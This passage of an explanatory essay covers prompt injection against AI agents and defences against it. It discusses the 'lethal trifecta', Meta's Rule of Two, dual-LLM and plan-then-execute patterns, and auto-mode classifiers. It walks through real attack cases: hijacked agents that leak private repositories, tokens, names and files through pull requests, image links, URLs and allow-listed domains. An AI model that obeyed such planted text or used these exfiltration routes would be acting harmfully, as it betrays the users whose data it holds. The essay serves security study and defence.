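# The "lethal trifecta" rule and design patterns for AI agents that resist prompt injection

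## How an agent is tricked into leaking data, and what the rule forbids

An AI agent has the lethal trifecta when it can access private data, read text that a stranger could have written, and send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three abilities into handing over its owner's data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison described this danger and drew from it the rule that one agent should never have all three. Many products that people want, such as email assistants, seem to need all three, so researchers have also worked on designs that would let an agent have them without letting an attacker use them.

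A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out some of that text as actions, using tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the web, reading an inbox, running code or sending an email. When the user makes a request, the model writes a call, which contains the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call or its answer.

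The weak point is the step where the program adds the tool's result to the model's input. If the tool fetched an email, the sender's words are now in the same text as the user's request. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, imagined an assistant called Marvin that reads and sends its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner a message telling Marvin to search the inbox for "password reset", forward any matches to the stranger's address, and then delete the evidence. If Marvin obeys, that is prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it should only have read as an instruction.

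### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web pages or emails as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers label parts of this sequence as user text or tool output, and they train models to act on the user text and use the tool output only as information.

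The labels are weak, so a command in a web page can work because it sounds like the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a classifier to recognise each passage's label from the models' internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then put text that sounded like a user's under the tool label. In three of the models, the classifier still rated it as user text, with an average probability between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

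Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Some websites carelessly build these commands by combining their own text with whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison shows the same mistake in a translation app. The developer writes "Translate the following into French" and attaches the user's text. If that text asks for a poem in the style of a pirate instead, there is a strong chance that the model will write the poem rather than translate the request.

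*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns that the two attacks have a similar cause but that prompt injection can't be fixed the same way. Web developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit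 what a confused model can do.

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model out of its own safety training, for example to get a recipe for napalm. Willison distinguishes the two. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model, and by his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, it requires the application to combine trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters because a developer who thinks prompt injection means embarrassing chatbot output will regard it as the model vendor's problem, and may then ship an email assistant that strangers can command.

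### The three legs, and a leak that had them all

Willison's conditions, the legs of the trifecta, are these:

- access to private data, which is often the reason for connecting a tool at all;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that would serve to steal the data, which he also calls exfiltration.

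Any tool that can request a web address provides the last leg of the trifecta, a way to send data out, because the address itself can carry the stolen data. An image in a chatbot's answer can do the same. The attacker's text tells the model to write an image link whose address ends in, for example, the encoded sales figures, and when the user's browser fetches the image, it sends the figures to the attacker's server. Willison's June 2025 post lists fourteen products in which he had seen data theft by prompt injection between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and xAI's Grok. The vendors mostly responded by closing the outgoing channel.

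A demonstration from May 2025 shows how the legs work together. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository and read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). GitHub also publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving language models access to tools. A user who connects this server to a model gives the model GitHub tools. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that these tools can access private repositories because they work on the user's own account.

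Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner took advantage of this arrangement. They set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game. The untrusted content was an issue they filed on the public repository. In it they wrote that the project's author deserved more recognition and did not care about privacy, and they proposed reading the introductory file in all of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author to the public one. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue and opened the private repositories, which held the private data. It then exfiltrated what it found by writing it into a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed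 the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Every tool in this attack worked as its makers intended, and Invariant Labs (which sells security products for agents) concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. Invariant Labs proposed using a rule in ordinary software to restrict the agent to one repository per session, so that it cannot carry data from a private repository to a public one. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls on public repositories for credentials, which would catch a leaked password but probably not a leaked salary.

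### Whom the rule is for

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that he had expected such leaks when people connected several MCP servers at once, but that GitHub's server "combines all three ingredients in a single package". The trifecta is easier to notice in a single server. More often, Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, users assemble it themselves from tools that each look harmless.

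In August 2025, the security firm Zenity Labs described an attack that can work even if nobody at the targeted company does much wrong. Companies often set up Zendesk, a customer-support system, to turn incoming emails into tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If a developer connects Jira to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to work through the tickets, a stranger's email can reach an agent that reads the company's code and can visit web addresses. The attackers' ticket asked the agent to find a "rotten apple" in the code and check it on a certain website. "Rotten apple" meant an access token, and the attackers used the phrase because it was less likely to make the model refuse. A company can give strangers access to its agent this way without anyone deciding to, because the connection between Zendesk and Jira may have been in place long before the developer added Cursor.

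This is why Willison addressed the rule to users. A vendor that sells a finished product chooses its tools and can close its channels, but it can't control what a customer combines afterwards. Developers can use design patterns, but a person plugging servers into a desktop app can only leave one out. In his talk, Willison complained that MCP hands critical security decisions to end users, who would have to understand the trifecta and check every new server against it, and he called this unreasonable. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own rule, because the people who most need the rule are badly placed to follow it.

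### Why 99% is a failing grade

Vendors sell filters meant to spot malicious instructions before they reach the model, and claim that these catch 95% of attacks or more. Willison has said since 2023 that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because attackers keep trying. He argues that no database would be safe if protection against SQL injection failed one time in a hundred.

Some arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

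1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a filter stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending them costs almost nothing, and they can go to different victims.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, while a hundred rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. The success rate can also differ from 1%. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public in 2026 to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret from it. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. That would have been almost impossible if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, so the true rate for those attackers against that assistant was probably far lower. Willison accepts that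 training has made injection much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which one success could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures are little evidence of how a more sophisticated attacker would fare. His reading of the evidence seems only partly right to me. The experiment does weaken the 1% figure, but not the point that an attacker chooses when to stop.

### Damage without theft, and two related rules

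The trifecta rule covers only data theft. An agent with no access to private data can still be tricked into deleting files or sending false messages, which takes just untrusted content and one dangerous tool.

The makers of Cline, a coding agent, learned this in early 2026. An agent that could run commands sorted the issues people filed on their GitHub repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title alone could make this agent install a package of the attacker's choosing. The sorting job had no access to the important secrets, so it seemed to lack one part of the trifecta. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published new releases, and code planted in the first job could steal the publishing key from the second. Cline was slow to act on Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker put out a tampered release, which luckily did nothing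 worse than install another agent.

Software security had a similar rule before AI agents existed. *The Rule Of 2*, guidance for programmers working on Chromium, the browser code underlying Google Chrome, allows them to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chromium added the rule in 2019 (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*). In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can let a malformed file corrupt the program's memory. Chromium programmers can satisfy the rule by rewriting the code in a safer language such as Rust. In an agent, the model corresponds to the unsafe language, and no safe replacement for it exists yet, so the designer can only restrict the agent's inputs or privileges.

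Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) draws on both Chromium and Willison. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to "sensitive systems or private data", and (C) it can "change state or communicate externally". Property C is broader than Willison's third leg because changing state includes any action that alters something, such as deleting a file or making a booking. Meta's rule therefore covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties must not run on its own; it needs human approval or another reliable check on its actions. Meta also allows an agent to switch which two properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

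Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the wider wording but noticed a flaw in Meta's diagram. It marked the overlap of A and C as "safe", although an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but applying the rule then depends heavily on knowing which systems matter. For example, anyone who had not thought about the cache would have classed Cline's sorting job as an agent without B.

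## Removing one leg in real products, and the case for relying on the model

A developer who follows the trifecta rule has to choose which leg to remove. An email assistant can't give up access to private data, because it has to read email to be useful. A coding agent often can, because a programmer can give it stand-ins for the real secrets. Willison (2026) advises using credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief who gets them gains little. But any restriction on access to private data has to cover every tool the agent has. Google's code editor Antigravity barred its agent from opening files that a project keeps out of its shared code, which is where programmers often store passwords. When the security firm PromptArmor attacked it in November 2025, the model bypassed the restriction by reading such a file through the command line.

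Untrusted content is hard to remove because strangers write so much of what people ask agents to read. Even a file a user uploads may have come from someone else. Sometimes a developer can remove part of the untrusted content with little effort. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) examined 43 attacks planted in HTML comments on GitHub, which does not display such comments to human readers. Deleting the comments before the agent read the page would have stopped all 43. It would also have deleted the hidden instructions that some projects legitimately leave for agents, and attackers could respond by moving to visible text.

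Willison considers the outgoing channel "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the product much less useful. An agent that summarizes an inbox has to read private mail and text written by strangers, but it only has to show the summary to the user. Ordinary software can also block a network request by a fixed rule, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

### Channels that are easy to miss

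To close the channel completely, a developer has to find every route by which data can leave, and image links are only the best-known one. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking product, could leak a company's client list. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so instructions hidden in a PDF could get the agent to "search" for an address containing the data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain external images, so opening one could leak data.

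Many vendors let an agent contact only the sites on an allow-list. This fails if an attacker can collect data from one of those sites. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers, and in January 2026 PromptArmor got it to upload a user's files there under the attacker's account. Antigravity's list included a site built to record incoming requests. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers from Noma Security registered and used to receive customers' details.

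Ariel Fogel, an AI security researcher at Pillar Security and contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, has seen allow-lists of commands help attackers too. In some attacks, the list had already approved the commands that the hijacked agent needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Three products that restrict the channel

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and offers an MCP server through which a coding agent can query them. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack in which a customer's support ticket contained instructions for a developer's agent to copy secret tokens into the ticket thread, where the customer could read them. The outgoing channel was the database. Supabase's read-only mode closes this channel by running the agent's queries as a database user that cannot write, but the agent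 can then no longer change data for the developer. The mode also covers only Supabase's tools, so an agent that can also fetch web pages can still leak data through those requests.

Anthropic restricted the web addresses that its Claude chat assistant could visit. Claude can remember facts from past conversations, and its web-fetch tool reads pages written by strangers, so an attacker could try to make Claude leak those facts in a web address. The tool refused any address that Claude had composed. It accepted addresses that the user had typed, that Anthropic's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched.

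In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited that last permission. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of links, and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by spelling out the name. Claude followed only links that Paul had supplied, but each one revealed a letter to his server, and Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This blocked the attack but made the tool less useful for research.

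OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts many channels at once. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, may not show images from the web, and cannot download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode do not work. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people at elevated risk.

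The mode leaves several things unprotected:

- An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer.
- In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps keep working unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI warns against letting the agent write to any app where an outsider might see the result.
- The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

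Willison liked the design because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect the rest from a determined attacker.

### The case for relying on the model

Restrictions protect only the people who leave them on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

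Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software approves or blocks actions instead of the user. A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for signs of an injection before the model reads them, and a classifier, itself a model, checks each action before Claude Code carries it out. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14. A later release extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

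Anthropic supported the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the reverse happened 6 times. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

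The testers may have been more careless than usual because their own code wasn't at stake. But the gap is very large, and the 97% approval rate comes from real users. Real sessions also provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

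The study shows that a classifier guards against dangerous commands better than a tired person does, but none of this evidence compares auto mode with removing a leg. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, fully accepts the study's finding but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers also faced obviously dangerous commands, whereas an attacker would try to make them look innocent.

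Anthropic has also tested auto mode against synthetic attacks, which the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic notes that these attacks were built to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

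### What no successes in 720 attempts can establish

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

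The count of 720 attempts seems to be for each model rather than a total for all three. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex without safeguards, succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 out of 720). Attacks on the three Claude models without auto mode succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

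(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 720, this gives a bound of about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If we count each scenario once, n is 72 and the bound is about 4%. An attacker who reached a thousand agents would expect about 4 successes at a rate of 0.4% and about 40 at 4%. The true rate may be far below both.

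The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted all but about 2 of the 2,160 attempts without it. There is better evidence that a reviewing model helps in the Codex results, where OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic tested the version available in July and acknowledges that OpenAI has since released another.

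Both bounds apply to attacks like those 72 and do not cover attackers who adapt. The testers had tuned their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them when the newer models resisted. Tuning attacks on one company's model also makes comparisons between companies uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns of this problem in its own injection test, in which the security firm Gray Swan used an attacking model it had trained against Claude.

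### What happened when attackers adapted

The day after the announcement, Willison replied to Anthropic that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to install a second, malicious package. Programmers follow such instructions all the time, so a classifier that checks whether an action fits the user's request would probably allow the installation.

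Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code after a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, which relays a report in The Register, says that he tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Still, they show that a bound of 0.4% or 4% is little guide to how often an attack designed for this particular system will succeed. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That claim is much weaker than Shihipar's, but it fits the announcement, which said that auto mode does not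 eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. He later accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the website. Each of its steps was a reasonable response to what it found. The result therefore does not refute Anthropic's claim about injections in the narrow sense, but it does count against relying on the model, because an attack can succeed without the model obeying the attacker's instructions.

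Other tests from late 2026 suggest that familiar attacks rarely work on the best models and that less familiar ones work more often. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. With fixed attack goals, a single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers instead aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 3.4% for Opus and 13.7% for Sol, and to 7.5% and 32.4% with three attempts. Causing a wrong result is different from theft, and single attempts at harmful goals of this kind succeeded only 1.4% and 2.1% of the time. Still, the fixed-goal figures alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

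The risk also depends heavily on which model a developer uses. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the average for five undefended models ranged from 13% to 23%, depending on the kind of work. The 43 real attacks from GitHub all failed against four of the five current models tested. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight, and once contacted the attacker's server and printed details of the system it was running on. Developers are likely to choose a small model for an agent that reads every new issue, because small models are cheap.

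Resistance can also make a model less useful. Faced with the same 43 attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases and Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. Someone who only wanted to stop an agent from handling an issue might do so by planting an obvious attack.

Willison predicted "a challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986, and hoped he would be wrong. The year's cases described so far do not fulfil his prediction. The tampered release of Cline came closest but did little damage, and the attacks on auto mode, Claude's web-fetch tool and the two Cowork products were demonstrations by researchers. However, the attacks on GitHub show that people outside research are also attempting attacks.

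### Redundancy or a guarantee

In September 2025, The Economist made a more general argument against demanding guarantees. Victorian engineers could not trust the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than necessary, and many still stand. The magazine wanted AI engineers likewise to accept that a model will sometimes fail, and to add enough margin that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Willison agreed that building on language models resembles physical engineering but rejected the approach for security, where he considers 99% a failing grade. Unlike a flaw in iron, an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest part of a system.

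He is right about layers that share a weakness. Two checks that each missed 7% of attacks would together miss about 0.5% if their failures were independent, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same attacks. The model, the probe and the classifier in auto mode all judge whether something looks harmful, so an attack made of harmless-looking steps may pass all three. Redundancy works better when the layers fail for different reasons. For example, a program that blocks connections to unknown servers will block them even when the request looks harmless.

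Rehberger's advice combines the two approaches. He would run unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restrict their network access, keep passwords and keys out of their reach, and monitor them. Restricting the network weakens one leg of the trifecta and withholding passwords and keys weakens another, while monitoring may catch attacks that get past both. Fogel likewise calls the trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences, since some attacks need only two of the properties. He also wants monitoring fast enough to stop a hijacked agent. Again, users may not put up with the extra work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a programmer who tires of that can turn off every approval request in Claude Code with a single setting.

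## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Auto mode lets a model read untrusted text and then tries to catch any resulting harmful action. A designer can instead build the software so that the text cannot lead to such an action, even if it misleads the model. The guiding principle of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a "consequential" action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Removing dangerous tools is not enough, because the agent's answer can also do harm, for example through a link that carries private data.

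The authors doubt that anyone can guarantee this for a general-purpose agent, which has powerful tools and is supposed to handle any task. Better training and filters may stop more attacks, but they offer no guarantee as long as they depend on today's kind of language model. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent, since researchers have worked for over a decade on pictures altered to fool classifiers and still have no full solution. The authors therefore give up generality and ask which useful agents a developer could build now that would stay secure even if the model inside them obeyed an injection.

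Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, called this trade-off unpopular but credible. He works on the assumption that an attacker who gets any text into a model's input controls everything the model writes next, including its tool calls.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Two years earlier, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged LLM receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined LLM reads the untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn malicious at any moment. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, runs the tools and stores untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1.

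Suppose the user types "Summarize my latest email":

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged LLM.
2. The privileged LLM writes a call to fetch the latest email and store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text. The privileged LLM sees only the name $VAR1.
4. The privileged LLM writes a second call, which tells the quarantined LLM to summarize $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and runs the quarantined LLM on it.
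6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and informs the privileged LLM that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged LLM writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary and shows it to the user.

Only the quarantined LLM reads the email, so an order in it to delete the whole inbox reaches a model that cannot delete anything. That model can still write a false summary or copy the order into the summary. The summary is therefore as untrusted as the email, and the controller must never show it to the privileged LLM.

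Willison allows one exception, for outputs that software can check. If the quarantined LLM sorts an email into one of several fixed categories, the controller can confirm that the output is exactly one of them and pass it on. An attacker may still cause the LLM to choose the wrong category but cannot add any words to the output.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and each new feature gives the programmer another chance to let untrusted text through to the privileged LLM by mistake, which would defeat all the other precautions. Attackers can also trick the user into helping them. An injection could make the quarantined LLM encode the private text from its prompt and tell the user to paste the result into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. A user who pastes in text from an attacker's page also sends it straight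 to the privileged LLM. Finally, an attacker may get the quarantined LLM to return the wrong recipient for a message, a flaw that Willison discussed in 2025 and that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, was designed to fix.

### How much the planner may learn

A planner that receives only variable names cannot make decisions that depend on the text's contents. For instance, a coding agent can hardly fix a bug if its planner receives $VAR1 in place of the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extended Willison's exception to cover such cases. Its quarantined LLM may return numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text.

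They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined LLM gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged LLM receives the median scores and the number of reviews. The scheduling agent receives a list of meeting times instead of the other person's emails. The bug-fixing agent receives a bug category and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

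| Task | Completed without the defence | Completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

No attack succeeded against the defended agents. This mainly confirms that the researchers built them correctly, because the design leaves no route for the injected sentences they tested. The completion rates are more informative. They did not fall for shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or times give the planner most of what it needs. They fell by about a third for bug fixing, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written explanation in a bug report. The restriction also doesn't stop false information. A dishonest review can still earn a high score, although the median limits the effect of any single review.

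The restriction on a quarantined LLM's output has to be very tight. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely use a stranger's documentation if that LLM first reduced it to a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubted that this was safe. His example was the 29-character name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which spells out a command for deleting files.

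### Five other patterns

The dual-LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The strictest is the action-selector pattern, in which the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text in the shop's data cannot hijack the model, because the model does not read it. But the developers have to foresee every request, and the product loses most of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

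The plan-then-execute pattern lets an agent do more. The model writes a complete list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the software then runs only those calls. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to john.doe@company.com. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, which is already in the plan, but can change what the email says.

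The pattern thus protects the agent's control flow (which actions it takes, in what order and under what conditions) but not its data flow (the values that go into those actions). *SPA* (2026) describes a transfer that runs exactly as the user intended except that the money goes to an attacker's bank account. Such an attack needs only a false account number, not an injected instruction. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares hijacking the control flow to running arbitrary code on someone else's computer, and corrupting the data flow to altering one value in a program that otherwise runs as written.

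If a plan contains conditions, false data can also affect which branch the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". An attacker puts a fake button on a page, the model that looks at the screen identifies it as real, and the agent follows steps the planner wrote for a different situation.

The more a fixed plan specifies, the more it protects. A file-organizing assistant might commit to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. If the plan leaves the commands' inputs open, an injection can still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A fixed plan also rules out tasks in which each step depends on the last. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can't use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another.

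In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list of steps. For the boss's schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result to the fixed address. A program can handle more tasks than a list because it can repeat steps and pass values between them. CaMeL develops this pattern in detail. As with a list, an injection can still manipulate the text of the email.

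The map-reduce pattern limits the damage one malicious document can do. In the paper's example, an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If a single model read all the files, instructions in one of them could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, and a further step collects the files marked yes and sends them. A malicious file can still get itself counted as an invoice, just as a fake invoice could, but it cannot affect the other files. For this to hold, the model that writes the final email must not read the files it attaches. The pattern suits only tasks that divide into separate pieces, so it would not help an agent compare two contracts clause by clause.

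The context-minimization pattern deals with a malicious user instead of a malicious document. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software deletes the customer's words before the model sees the results and writes its reply. Anything the model wrote before the deletion may still carry the attack. In a medical chatbot, for instance, a patient's injection could survive in the model's summary of the symptoms. The designer can delete the summary too, but then the model cannot respond to anything the patient said.

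### An email assistant in three designs

The paper's case study of an email and calendar assistant shows how much risk remains under these patterns. The assistant answers questions about the user's projects, tells regular collaborators about a vacation, and replies to emails with the information the sender wants. An attacker can send the user emails and calendar invitations, and may try to steal information, send messages in the user's name, or hide messages from the user.

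In one design, the user confirms every consequential action. Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against exempting emails to coworkers, since an attacker could use one to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous. Checking an email is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant on a watch. A careful user would notice a wrong recipient but probably miss data encoded in invisible characters. Users also grow less careful with each request, as the approval rates in Claude Code suggest.

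An assistant with a fixed plan decides which actions to take before it opens any email, so an email cannot make it delete messages or send an extra one. The plan has to leave some details open, because a request to notify "my regular collaborators" means writing to people the assistant has yet to identify. The recipients and text of its messages therefore still depend on what it reads. When the user asks it to answer an attacker's email, hidden instructions in that email can make it look up additional confidential information and encode it in the reply.

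In the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined LLM drafts the reply and the privileged LLM sends it without reading it. The attacker still cannot choose the action, but can influence what the reply says. The quarantined LLM can include any private data it has received, along with false requests or new injections aimed at whoever reads the reply.

Neither model has all three parts of the trifecta, but the assistant as a whole does. At the user's request, it reads a stranger's email, searches private mail and sends the result back to the stranger. An attacker doesn't need to change the control flow when the approved plan already sends them information. The designer can reduce the damage by giving the quarantined LLM only the emails that the reply requires, but someone then has to choose those emails without relying on the attacker's message.

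### What later tests found

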